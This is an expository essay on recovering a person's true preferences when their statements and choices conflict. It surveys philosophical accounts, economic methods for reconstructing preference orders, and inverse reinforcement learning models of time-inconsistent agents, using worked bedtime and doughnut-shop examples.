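Arpaly seems right to reject the rule, but Huck's case needs care because readers side with his action on the grounds that slavery is wrong, which is not evidence about what he values. An observer who always credited people with whichever attitude he admired more would learn only about his own values. Huck's treatment of Jim throughout their journey is better evidence, and an observer can weigh it without approving of either side of Huck's conflict.

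The same test gives different results for different sleepers. One woman may be cheerful after her late nights, never regret them, and think of them as the best part of her day, so her statement that she ought to sleep more is the exception, like Emily's belief about chemistry. Another may be irritable every morning, set alarms for bedtime and resent the series for being so hard to stop, which makes the late nights the exception. Avery and colleagues' students probably included both kinds, since most regretted at least some late nights but a minority never did.

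Defenders of the traditional view reply that someone who ignores her own conclusion has reasoned badly, even if she does the right thing. That is a fair criticism of Huck's reasoning, but an observer can accept it and still rely on what Huck did to learn what he values. A bigger problem for the observer is that there is no agreed way to count attitudes. "Sleep is good for my health, my work and my mood" could be one belief or three, and when the attitudes on each side are close in number, the answer may depend on how the observer divides them.

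### Neither valuing sleep nor failing to

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that in some conflicts of this kind, there is no hidden fact about what the person really believes. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), he describes Juliet, a professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent. Yet Black students never look bright to her, and a clever remark from one surprises her more than it would from a white student. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and think in the ways typical of that belief. Juliet has some of the dispositions typical of believing that all races are equally intelligent and lacks others, and a description of which ones she has would leave out nothing about what she believes.

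Schwitzgebel later extended this account to attitudes in general, comparing them to character traits. If a man is talkative with his friends and silent with strangers, we don't assume that he must secretly be either outgoing or shy. Similarly, if the sleeper plans early nights, regrets late ones and starts the episode every evening, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether she values sleep. The earlier Bayes' rule calculation assumed that she prefers either sleep or the episode. If neither is plainly true of her, the question was badly chosen, even though the calculation gave a precise probability of 0.35 that she prefers sleep. The observer would do better to predict what she will say in the afternoon and what she will do at eleven.

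Campbell and Schwitzgebel both treat attitudes as dispositions. Campbell placed each person at one point on a scale, but Schwitzgebel allows a person's dispositions to be mixed in ways that no single scale could represent.

His view could lead an observer to stop looking too soon, because a list of dispositions doesn't explain why a person has them. Present bias might produce the sleeper's whole pattern from one stable evaluation of sleep and television. It would also predict something the list leaves out, such as how much she would pay in the morning to guarantee an early night. An observer should probably try such explanations before concluding that the question has no answer. In practice, he may also have to take a side. If her flatmate has to decide whether to switch off the internet at eleven, hearing that she is somewhere in between doesn't help him.

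### Plans that cover many nights

DesRoches would have the flatmate look at her long-term plans. His proposal concerns people with a value commitment, the stable kind of valuing described earlier, which includes caring emotionally about what they value. When they follow a plan based on such a commitment, their choices express what he calls values-based preferences. He counts these as their true preferences even on days when they act otherwise.

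An agent with a plan can deal with temptation in several ways. DesRoches returns to Joe, who is about to enter a cafeteria and knows that the cake will tempt him. If Joe is *myopic*, he ignores the problem and takes the cake. If he is *sophisticated*, he drinks a litre of water beforehand to reduce his craving, and then takes the fruit. If he is *resolute*, he sticks to his plan and takes the fruit without the discomfort of drinking the water, which is why DesRoches recommends resoluteness. A sophisticated sleeper might give her laptop to a friend for the evening and miss both episodes, while a resolute one watches the first and then goes to bed.

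A resolute person can still sometimes act against a commitment. If Joe eats healthily 99 times out of 100, his overall diet is healthy, and no exact number of slices of cake marks the point where it becomes unhealthy. He may also reconsider his commitment and drop it. Finally, an urge may be strong enough to justify an exception, which DesRoches explains using David Gauthier's threshold of immediacy. An urge is above the threshold if a person would choose to act on it even if that meant acting on every other urge of the same strength.

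The earlier model of present bias shows where the threshold lies. Suppose again that β is 0.5 and that a late night costs the student 8 the next day. At bedtime, watching an episode worth e has a net value of e − 4. Each later night of the same kind is worth 0.5(e − 8) to her now. If giving in tonight means giving in on n later nights too, she does so only if

(e − 4) + 0.5n(e − 8) > 0.

When she considers tonight alone, the threshold is 4, as before. If one later night depends on her choice, the threshold rises to 5.3. It reaches 7.3 with nine later nights and 7.9 with 99. That is close to 8, the value above which her morning plan would allow a late night, so considering a hundred nights together almost removes the effect of her present bias. By this standard, staying up is a mistake for an ordinary episode worth 5 but not for a series finale worth 9.

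DesRoches would therefore conclude that a sleeper who is really committed to early nights prefers them, and that most of her unplanned late nights are errors by her own standards. But an observer can't tell from a late night whether it was an error, an exception that her plan allows, or a sign that she has given up the plan. DesRoches accepts that values-based preferences are hard to infer and leaves the methods to economists, some of whom doubt that people have "true" preferences at all.

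The cases of Emily and Huck are a problem here too, because a person can be committed to the wrong thing. DesRoches can partly answer the first case, because Emily's sadness suggests that she no longer cares about chemistry in the way a value commitment requires, so quitting need not go against such a commitment. Huck's case is harder to answer, since his guilt shows that he feels strongly about the principle he breaks.

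An observer looking for lasting commitments should also be wary when a person's words and actions suddenly agree. Alison McIntyre, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, compares two people who break a resolution. One admits that she should have kept it, and the other persuades herself that it was never important. McIntyre argues that the first is usually more rational, even though only she acts against her current judgement. So if the sleeper announces at eleven that sleep is overrated, her words match her actions, but she may just be making an excuse to watch another episode. An observer could check whether she still holds that view by asking her again at breakfast.

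## Recovering one preference order from contradictory rankings

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, show how an observer might use two conflicting rankings from the same person. They describe a voter who ranks three political parties Left, Centre, Right on one occasion and Centre, Right, Left on another, for no reason that bears on the voter's interests. They assume that the voter has one underlying preference order and that something distorts it in the answers. An observer who makes a specific assumption about how the distortion works can test that assumption and sometimes recover the order.

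### Small errors

Rubinstein and Salant call the observer's collection of rankings a *behavioural data set*. It can contain self-reports and rankings the observer infers from choices in different frames. A frame is any detail that influences a choice without affecting how good the options are for the person, such as where a cafeteria puts the cake. A woman's statement about bedtimes and the pattern of her actual bedtimes can therefore belong to the same data set.

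A *distortion function*, D, lists every ranking that a person with a given underlying order might display. An underlying order ≻ is *D-consistent* with a data set Λ if

Λ ⊆ D(≻)

or in words, if every ranking in the data set is on the list for that order. In the standard theory of rational choice, the list contains only the order itself, so two different rankings are enough to refute the theory. Other distortion functions are more forgiving. If no order is consistent with the data, the observer has to give up his assumption about the distortion.

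For the voter, Rubinstein and Salant assume that errors are small. The parties are evenly spaced in value, and the voter misjudges each of them by less than the gap between neighbours. Neighbouring parties can then change places in an answer, but parties two places apart cannot:

if x ≻ y ≻ z, the voter always reports x above z.

The voter's first answer puts Left two places above Right. If Right were really better than Left, the answer would have reversed two parties that it ranks two places apart, which small errors can't do, wherever Centre really stood. So Left is better than Right. By the same argument, the second answer shows that Centre is better than Left. The observer can therefore conclude that the true order is Centre, Left, Right.

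The same reasoning applies to bedtimes. Suppose a woman says she ranks them, from best to worst, 11 pm, midnight, 2 am. In practice she goes to bed at midnight when she can. On evenings out, when the only trains home would get her to bed at 11 or at 2, she takes the later one. Her choices imply the ranking midnight, 2 am, 11 pm. Her statement puts 11 two places above 2, and her choices put midnight two places above 11. If her errors are too small to reverse options two places apart, her underlying order must be midnight, 11 pm, 2 am.

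This differs from both what she says and what she does. On this account, she slightly overrates an early night when she talks about it and a very late one when she is out. The observer did not have to decide whether her words or her actions are more trustworthy.

| Ranking that fits her choices | Underlying orders that remain possible |
|---|---|
| 11, midnight, 2 | 11, midnight, 2; midnight, 11, 2; 11, 2, midnight |
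| Midnight, 11, 2 | 11, midnight, 2; midnight, 11, 2 |
| 11, 2, midnight | 11, midnight, 2; 11, 2, midnight |
| Midnight, 2, 11 | Midnight, 11, 2 |
| 2, 11, midnight | 11, 2, midnight |
| 2, midnight, 11 | None |

*What a woman's choices imply if she says "11, midnight, 2" and her errors are small.*

The observer learns least when the agent's words and actions give the same ranking, because the second ranking adds nothing and three orders remain possible. A conflicting ranking rules out more of these orders, unless the conflict is too large for small errors to explain.

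With only two bedtimes, the method can't determine which one she prefers. The two options are neighbours, so someone who prefers either one might report or choose the other. Both orders are therefore consistent with any data, even if she says "11" and always goes to bed at 11. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule supported a conclusion from one statement and one contrary choice only because it included assumed probabilities for each error, whereas a distortion function specifies only which errors are possible.

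Even spacing is also a strong assumption. If 11 and midnight are almost equally good for her and 2 am is far worse, taking the late train is not a small error.

### Different distortions, different orders

Rubinstein and Salant's framework allows for many other distortions. In one of their examples, a shop puts some of its products near the till, and these can rise in a customer's ranking while the rest keep their relative order. Suppose that social approval highlights 11 pm when the woman speaks, and that the fun of being out highlights 2 am when she chooses. Then the observer can infer little from 11 coming first in her statement, or from 2 beating 11 in her choices. But midnight, which is never highlighted, beats 2 in her statement and beats both other times in her choices. The observer can conclude that midnight is best for her, though not which of the others comes second.

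The woman may instead be satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. This suits bedtimes, because they come in a fixed order and nobody can go back to an earlier one. In the version without recall, a person who finds nothing good enough ends up with the last option. The woman stops at midnight when she could stay up until 2, so midnight must be good enough. She passes up 11 even when 2 is the only later option, so 11 must not be good enough. Midnight therefore ranks above 11. But 2 am could belong anywhere in her order, because she may end up there only when she has run out of alternatives. Her statement also fits if, in the afternoon, all three times seem good enough and she lists them in the order they come.

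If the observer can't tell which of these distortions is at work, Rubinstein and Salant would have him keep every order that is consistent with at least one of them. All the orders he keeps here put midnight above 11, but this result depends on which distortions he considers. If he thinks her statement is accurate and present bias distorts only her choices, he will put 11 first.

### Ranking only what no choice contradicts

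Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, which avoids assumptions about distortion. Rubinstein and Salant apply the same rule to rankings of any kind, so x must come above y in every one. For the woman, this rule puts midnight above 2 am but does not rank 11 pm against either. If the only options are 11 pm and midnight, and she says one and does the other, the rule does not rank them.

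Writing alone in 2016, Bernheim defended leaving such gaps unfilled. If the lowest price someone will accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how she is asked, he concludes that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her and doesn't try to narrow the range. The drawback is that further evidence can never fill a gap, because another ranking can add disagreements but can't remove existing ones.

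The observer can fill some gaps by first discarding choices based on a misunderstanding, as Bernheim recommends. For example, he could ignore a night when the woman thought it was eleven but it was already one, but not a night when she knew the time and wanted to stay out, even if he thinks she enjoys going out too much. Bernheim argues that economic research has never shown that people like something "too much".

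He also would not treat her statement as equal to a choice. He uses what people say about their well-being mainly to predict what they would choose in unobserved situations. If the observer counts only her choices, Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives the complete order midnight, 2 am, 11 pm. It leaves gaps only if the observer also counts her words.

It seems safe to accept a comparison on which all the evidence agrees, but Rubinstein and Salant show that even this can be wrong. In their example, someone ranks four options twice. With bedtimes in place of their letters, the rankings are:

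- 10 pm, 11 pm, midnight, 2 am
- 2 am, 11 pm, midnight, 10 pm

Both rankings put 11 pm above midnight. Suppose that anyone who reverses two options also reverses everything between them. One of the rankings must have reversed 10 pm and 2 am. If 11 pm and midnight lie between them in the true order, that ranking has reversed those as well. It puts 11 pm above midnight, so midnight must be better. The other ranking also puts 11 pm above midnight, so it contains one small mistake.

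Rubinstein and Salant check the remaining cases and find that only two orders fit:

- 10 pm, midnight, 11 pm, 2 am
- 2 am, midnight, 11 pm, 10 pm

Both contradict the one comparison on which the two rankings agreed. Perhaps few real people make mistakes in this pattern, but the example shows that accepting unanimous evidence means assuming that no error affects every ranking in the same way.

Limited attention is a more ordinary source of such errors. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describe a problem they credit to Masatlioglu and colleagues. If a person always notices one option and never notices another that she would like better, she will choose the first every time. Bernheim and Rangel's rule then wrongly ranks the first option higher.

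### Counting reversals

Apesteguia and Ballester propose a different compromise, the swaps index, which always produces a complete order. For each possible order P, the observer counts how many available options P ranks above the one the person actually chose. He adds these numbers up over all her choices and keeps the order with the smallest total:

I = min over P of Σ f(A, a) × |{x in A : x P a}|

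Here f(A, a) is the share of observations in which she faces the menu A and chooses a. The expression between the bars is the number of options on the menu that would have to swap places with a to make her choice the best one. An index of zero means a single preference order explains all her choices.

With only one pair of options, the formula just returns the observer's assumption about the relative importance of speech and action. Suppose he treats her statement as a choice of 11 over midnight with weight w, and her behaviour as the opposite choice with weight 1 − w. Ranking 11 first then incurs a penalty of 1 − w, and ranking midnight first incurs a penalty of w. The order with the smaller penalty is always the one he gave more weight.

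If an analyst follows Apesteguia and Ballester and weights observations by frequency, a person's one statement has a weight of 1/31 against her thirty late nights, so the recovered order matches her behaviour. If she repeats the statement every morning, the weights are equal and the result is a tie, even though saying something thirty times doesn't make it thirty times more credible.

With three bedtimes, a compromise is possible. The table shows the number of reversals on the four menus with at least two bedtimes.

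| Order | Reversals of her statement | Reversals of her choices | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, midnight, 2 | 0 | 3 | 3(1 − w) |
| Midnight, 11, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 + w |
| Midnight, 2, 11 | 4 | 0 | 4w |

*Reversals that three orders require. The other three orders always do worse than the best of these.*

The order she states has the lowest total if her statement gets more than half the weight, and the order that fits her choices has the lowest total if her statement gets less than a third. In between, the best order is a compromise, midnight, 11, 2, which is the same order that followed from small errors. This result depends on including the menu with all three bedtimes. If the observer leaves that menu out, the totals become 2(1 − w), 1 and 2w, and the compromise can at best tie.

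The swaps index can also contradict Bernheim and Rangel's rule. In an example that follows one of Apesteguia and Ballester's, a man's choices over 100 nights are:

- 11 over midnight on 49 nights
- midnight over 2 am on 49 nights
- midnight, when all three are available, on one night
- 2 am over 11 on one night

He has never chosen 11 when 2 was available, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule puts 2 above 11. The swaps index puts 11 first, midnight second and 2 last, which requires only two reversals in 100 nights. The swaps ranking seems better, because his other 98 choices provide a lot of indirect evidence about how he ranks 11 and 2.

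Economists have several other measures of inconsistency, most of them designed for shoppers' choices. Houtman and Maks measure the smallest share of observations that must be removed for the rest to fit one order. Afriat's measure is the smallest percentage by which every budget must be cut to remove the contradictions, and Varian's allows a different percentage for each purchase. The money pump index adds up what a trader could earn by exploiting cycles in a shopper's choices.

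Unlike these measures, the swaps index counts how far down the person's own order each choice lies. Apesteguia and Ballester applied it to an experiment in which 128 participants aged 7, 11 or 21 each chose from 11 menus. Dropping two of one participant's choices would have removed every contradiction, but those two choices required five swaps. Another participant had three choices to drop but needed only three swaps. The second participant is therefore less consistent than the first by Houtman and Maks's measure, but more consistent by the swaps index.

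### When the count finds the true order

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps index recovers a person's true order under one main condition. Whenever x is better than y, she must choose x at least as often as y across all menus that contain both, and strictly more often if the data include a choice between just the two. The true order then has the smallest total, and it is the only order that does if every menu appears in the data.

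The proof starts from any wrong order, which must rank two adjacent options the wrong way round. Swapping them affects only the menus that contain both, and since she chooses the better option at least as often as the worse one, the swap never raises the total. Repeating this step leads to the true order.

Several standard models of error satisfy the condition. In random utility models, the person adds an independent random error to each option's value when she chooses. In tremble models, she chooses her best option more than half the time and otherwise chooses another by mistake. The condition also holds if controlling her actions takes effort.

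But the swaps index fails if a person usually chooses the option she likes less. The students in the Kok study went to bed later than they intended on more than half of all nights. If they preferred their intended bedtime on all of those nights, the index would wrongly rank staying up above it.

Inattention has the same effect. Suppose a woman prefers going to bed at 11 to going at midnight, but she loses track of time and thinks of going at 11 only one night in five. She goes to bed at midnight on the other four, so the swaps index ranks midnight first. Apesteguia and Ballester have a version of the index for such cases, which weights some reversals more heavily than others. It ranks 11 first only if each choice of 11 counts more than four times as much as each choice of midnight. To justify that weighting, the observer would have to know how often she overlooks 11.

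### Whether there is an order to recover

A deeper objection is that she may have no underlying preference order. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences behind them. They argue that these economists picture a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts her decisions, but don't explain how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

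They imagine a SuperReasoner with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a computer's memory. In every other way he is like Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and what it would do to his health, but these facts may not settle whether pleasure or health matters more. If they don't, he can follow his inclination towards whatever is in front of him without making any error of reasoning. His choices would then depend on the display, and there would be no hidden preference for the observer to find.

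Infante and his co-authors accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as when a household that wants cheap energy signs up for the more expensive of two otherwise identical tariffs. But in an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Even if it is irrational for the two figures to differ so much, nothing shows which one is wrong.

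Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, disputes the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis. According to his critics, his example is someone who cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges. An observer can conclude that this person prefers fruit without believing in an inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, point out that regret depends on context too. If Joe, who is choosing between cake and fruit, had reached the counter without enough money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. A woman who at breakfast regrets her late night might likewise have regretted missing the fun if she had gone home early.

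Passing Rubinstein and Salant's test is only weak evidence against this objection. If the woman had no underlying order and her choices followed a ranking picked at random, she would still pass five times out of six, because five of the six possible rankings in the table for small errors leave at least one order possible. The test becomes stricter with more options. A random second ranking passes 46 percent of the time with four options and 7 percent with six. An observer who wants evidence that she has an order should therefore ask her about many bedtimes.

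Bernheim's position is the best reply, because it concedes most of the objection. He calls true preferences "fictions" and thinks people weigh the different aspects of their lives only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. The weights may change with the context, so two well-informed judgements can conflict without either being a mistake. He still thinks an observer should respect the judgements that don't conflict. If the woman takes midnight over 2 am in every context, he can say midnight is better for her without assuming she has a complete ranking. He can't say whether 11 is better than either, and there may be no fact about her that would settle it.

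That doesn't help someone who has to decide for her, like the flatmate with the internet switch. Naik and Reck suggest treating it as uncertain which frame reveals what is good for her, and giving each frame a weight. Suppose she values bedtimes of 11 pm, midnight and 2 am at 10, 8 and 5 in the afternoon, and at 4, 10 and 7 at night. With equal weights, the averages are 7, 9 and 6, so midnight ranks first, then 11 pm, then 2 am. If the flatmate has no basis for choosing weights and judges each bedtime by its lower value, the scores are 4, 8 and 5, and 2 am moves ahead of 11 pm.

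Naik and Reck assume that one of the frames reveals her real preferences, which Infante and his co-authors would deny. The flatmate also has to compare the strength of her preferences across frames. If he doubled all the night-time numbers, her choices at night would stay the same, but the equal-weight averages would be 9, 14 and 9.5, and 2 am would again rank above 11. Naik and Reck compare this to the old problem of weighing one person's gain against another's loss, and they don't claim to have solved it.

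## Inferring the utilities of a walker who gives in to temptation

Rubinstein and Salant started from rankings, but people's actions often come in sequences, such as a walk to lunch or an evening at home. Machine learning researchers have developed methods for inferring utilities, which they usually call rewards, from such sequences. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an agent's actions and estimates the rewards that would explain them, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it learns which actions bring the most reward. Estimating the rewards requires a behavioural model, a rule for how an agent with given rewards would act.

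### Treating lapses as noise

*Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2004) proposed two algorithms for agents whose choices conflict. Nielsen and Jensen describe a decision with an influence diagram, a network that links the agent's decisions to chance events and utilities. Earlier methods assumed that some utility function could explain everything the agent did.

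Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005), in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*, show why that assumption causes trouble. Each observed choice gives the observer an inequality, because a rational agent picks the option with the higher expected utility. Suppose the next episode has a 70 percent chance of being good. If the sleeper watches it, the observer concludes that

0.7u(good) + 0.3u(dull) ≥ u(sleep).

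If she goes to bed the next night in the same circumstances, the reverse inequality also holds, so the two sides must be equal. After enough conflicts like this, the only utility function left is one that gives every option the same value.

Nielsen and Jensen treat inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true utility function. Their first algorithm processes all the observations in one batch. The second adapts as observations arrive, which suits people whose preferences change over time. In their tests, both approached the true utilities after very few observations. They are credited on LessWrong with the first algorithms of this kind to allow for inconsistent behaviour.

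But a deviation that looks random may have a cause that the observer's model leaves out. Hansen and colleagues imagine a bus driver who stays up late on Monday nights to watch football and drives differently on Tuesdays. If the model doesn't include football, the driver's preferences seem to change every week.

Later researchers usually put the randomness into the behavioural model itself. Under the noisy-choice rule, also called softmax or Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action a is proportional to

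e^(αU(a))

where U(a) is its utility. If α is zero, the agent chooses at random, and the larger α is, the more reliably she picks the best option. For two options, the rule becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(U(a) − U(b)).

This has the same form as Kaiser's formula for attitudes, with a difference in utility in place of the difference between attitude and cost.

The rule always gives the higher utility to whatever a person does more often. The students in the Kok study went to bed late on 54 percent of nights, so if α is 1, the inferred utility of staying up is 0.16 higher than that of going to bed on time. For someone who is late nine nights in ten, the difference is 2.2. If a bias keeps people up on most nights, the inferred utilities will wrongly show that they prefer staying up.

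### A walk past the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) added time inconsistency and false beliefs to the noisy-choice rule. Its agents walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. One heads for a vegetarian cafe but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead.

For example, suppose a doughnut gives the walker 6 units of utility when she reaches the shop and −5 one step later, when she feels the effects. The cafe gives her 4. She divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + d. At the start, the shop is 3 steps away and the cafe is 5, so she prefers the cafe, which is worth 4/6 = 0.67, to the doughnut, which is worth 6/4 − 5/5 = 0.5. At the shop door, she prefers the doughnut, because it is now worth 6 − 5/2 = 3.5 and the cafe, still 2 steps away, is worth 4/3 = 1.33.

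| Steps to the shop | Value of the doughnut | Value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 3.50 | 1.33 |

*How the walker values each meal as she approaches the shop.*

This is called hyperbolic discounting. Under the earlier formula with β, she would change her mind only when the doughnut was immediate, but here she changes it a step before she reaches the door. Without discounting, the doughnut is worth 1 in total and the cafe 4, so in that sense she prefers the cafe throughout.

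A naive walker, who expects to stick to her plan, takes the direct route and gives in. A sophisticated walker knows that the direct route ends with a doughnut, which is worth 0.5 to her at the start. If she can avoid the shop by a detour that reaches the cafe in 6 steps, the cafe is worth 4/7 = 0.57, so she takes the detour. If the detour takes 8 steps, the cafe is worth only 0.44, so she takes the direct route and gets the doughnut.

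Evans and colleagues express all this in two equations:

C(a; s, d) ∝ e^(αEU(a; s, d))

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′; s′, d + 1)]

C is the probability that she takes action a in situation s, and EU is the action's expected utility. The delay d is how far in the future the choice lies, so it is zero when she acts. k is how steeply she discounts (1 in the table). E is an average over the next situation s′ and her next action a′. The naive walker predicts her next action with C(a′; s′, d + 1), as if the choice would still be in the future when she makes it. The sophisticated walker uses C(a′; s′, 0), the rule she will actually follow.

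The observer doesn't know her utilities U, her beliefs p about which places are open, her type Y (naive, sophisticated or without discounting), k or α. He estimates them all together with Bayes' rule:

P(U, p, Y, k, α | actions) ∝ P(actions | U, p, Y, k, α) × P(U, p, Y, k, α)

Evans and colleagues start with every value in a fixed range equally likely, and their program works through the combinations on a grid.

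If there were only one doughnut shop, the naive walk would reveal very little, since someone who had wanted a doughnut all along would take the same path. Evans and colleagues therefore include a second, identical branch slightly closer to the start, which the walker ignores. Suppose that branch is 2 steps from the start, so its doughnut is worth 0.75 to her when she sets out. If the cafe gives her utility u, she ignores the nearer branch only if u/6 is more than 0.75, and she gives in at the other one only if u/3 is less than 3.5. If her choices contain no noise, u must therefore be between 4.5 and 10.5. Alternatively, she might not know that the nearer branch is open, or she might be choosing almost at random. The program assigns a probability to each of these explanations too.

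In a further test, the same agent eats out three times. She goes to the doughnut shop twice and takes the long way round to the cafe once. The program still assigned a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) to her preferring the cafe. This probability was higher when Evans and colleagues assigned a lower prior probability to very noisy choices. A model without time inconsistency implies that she prefers doughnuts and that the detour was noise, so its predictions of what she will do next are vague.

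The detour matters so much because neither simple preference explains it. A walker who just liked the cafe would have taken the direct route, and one who just liked doughnuts would not have walked to the cafe. Still, a probability of 0.59 means odds of only 1.4 to 1, which is weak support for the cafe.

### How people judge the same walks

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements to check whether they are reasonable. In one experiment, 120 people saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe, then rated explanations of the naive walk or the detour. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

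When 71 people who had not seen the earlier walks wrote their own explanations, they gave false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than time inconsistency (giving in to temptation). One wrote that the walker "did not know there was a closer location". The program's three highest-scoring explanations were the same as people's. It also ranked temptation below the others, because temptation fits the walks only if the walker's utilities fall in a narrow range.

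Finally, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54 percent concluded that the walker preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues treat this as agreement with the program's 0.59, but that number is a level of confidence, not a share of people. If all 50 people had been 59 percent confident, all of them should have answered "the cafe". The result is also compatible with an even split, whether the margin of error is the 7 points given in the paper or the usual 95 percent margin for 50 people, which is about 14. Still, it suggests that many people don't simply count choices, since counting would have favoured the doughnuts.

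In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) tested people's inferences from many more choices, none involving temptation. They gave 85 students 47 cards each, and every card showed what someone had chosen and what they had turned down. Half of the students saw bags of sweets, and the others saw sets of electric shocks. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet, or could tolerate a particular shock, called X.

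The researchers predicted the rankings by applying Bayes' rule to the noisy-choice rule. In a simplified example, each sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser. Before she chooses anything, the chance that X is worth 2 is 0.4.

| She takes | She turns down | Chance that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A bag with X and A | A bag with X and B | 0.40 |
| A bag with X and A | A bag with B | 0.45 |
| A bag with X | A bag with A | 0.51 |
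| A bag with X | A bag with A and a bag with B | 0.56 |

*How strongly four choices suggest a liking for X, calculated from an example by Jern and colleagues.*

The first choice is no evidence that she likes X, because she gets X either way. The second is weak evidence, because she may have wanted A or just more sweets. The last is the strongest, because she gave up two alternatives and got only X. The students' rankings correlated with the predictions at 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks.

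By the same reasoning, if a woman watches the series while eating pizza with friends, that is weak evidence that she likes it. Turning down a party and a film to go to bed is much stronger evidence that she values sleep than leaving a dull programme would be. An observer who only counts late nights ignores these differences.

But Jern and colleagues tested how people interpret choices, not whether those interpretations are correct. The work of Evans and colleagues has the same limitation, and they list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

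### Learning the bias from data

An observer who assumes the wrong bias can badly misjudge an agent's preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. An observer who explains everything by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that he enjoys writing late at night.

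Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias too. They trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planner, the process that turns rewards into actions, and then searched for the rewards that would make the network act as the agent did. No amount of data can separate rewards from an unrestricted planner, as the next section explains, so they assumed that the agent plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the observer knows the agent's rewards in some tasks, or that the agent is close to optimal.

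The researchers tested the method on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids, using 8,000 examples of behaviour. In the version with some known rewards, the observer knew them for 7,000 examples. They scored each method by planning the best route for the rewards it inferred, then measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward that route earned.

Averaged over twelve kinds of agent, the networks that learned the bias scored 89.5 percent when some rewards were known and 86.4 percent when none were. A network that assumed noisy choice scored 79.7 percent, and one that assumed perfect choice scored 67 percent. But a neural network only approximates planning. For an agent who planned perfectly, an exact planner scored 98.1 percent, about ten points more than the networks. Shah and colleagues concluded that the accuracy lost through approximation outweighs the benefit of learning the bias.

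| Simulated agent | Exact planner that assumes perfect choice | Learned planner, some rewards known | Learned planner, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 98.1 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive discounter | 96.1 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Naive discounter with noise | 47.7 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Sophisticated discounter | 96.7 | 91.8 | 87.9 |
| Sophisticated discounter with noise | 48.0 | 98.8 | 77.0 |

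*Percentage of the possible reward, from the appendix by Shah and colleagues. Their main text gives 86.2 instead of 88.5.*

Their conclusion fits the results for agents that make no random errors. The exact planner did well even when such an agent discounted hyperbolically, probably because the agent usually ended up at the best square and so revealed where it was. For hyperbolic discounters who also make random errors, as people surely do, the planners that learned the bias did far better than the exact one, even when the observer knew none of the rewards. Knowing some of the rewards raised the scores above 98 percent, but nobody has 7,000 tasks in which real people's true rewards are known.

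### What a discounter's behaviour leaves open

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) work out mathematically how much an observer could learn if he already knew exactly how the agent discounts. They assume he also knows the environment, the amount of noise and the exact probability of every action.

They illustrate the types of agent with a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits 30, and a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. In advance, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than the 0 for going home. A naive agent buys the membership and goes home, and a sophisticated one never buys it. A resolute agent, like the one DesRoches recommends, buys it and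 exercises.

The main results concern episodic environments, which are certain to end within a fixed number of steps. Let Q(s, a) be the value, as the agent sees it, of taking action a in situation s and then continuing as she expects to. For naive or sophisticated agents who follow the noisy-choice rule, Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

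for every situation and action. Φ can be any function of the situation. The observer can therefore learn how much better one action seems to the agent than another in the same situation, but nothing more about her rewards.

At the shop door, the walker's doughnut gives her 6 and then −5, which is worth 6 − 5/2 = 3.5 to her there. Another walker gets 2 from the doughnut and then 3 more, which is also worth 2 + 3/2 = 3.5. Both value the cafe at 1.33 from the door, so they choose the doughnut equally often. But without discounting, the cafe is worth 4, while the doughnut is worth 1 to the first walker and 5 to the second, so only the first is making a mistake by her own undiscounted standard.

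Watching the walkers earlier in the walk doesn't help. One step from the door, the doughnut is worth 1.33 to the first walker and 2 to the second, but the difference disappears if the second also dislikes that step of pavement by 0.67. Skalse and Abate show that an observer can always make such adjustments, whatever function Φ is.

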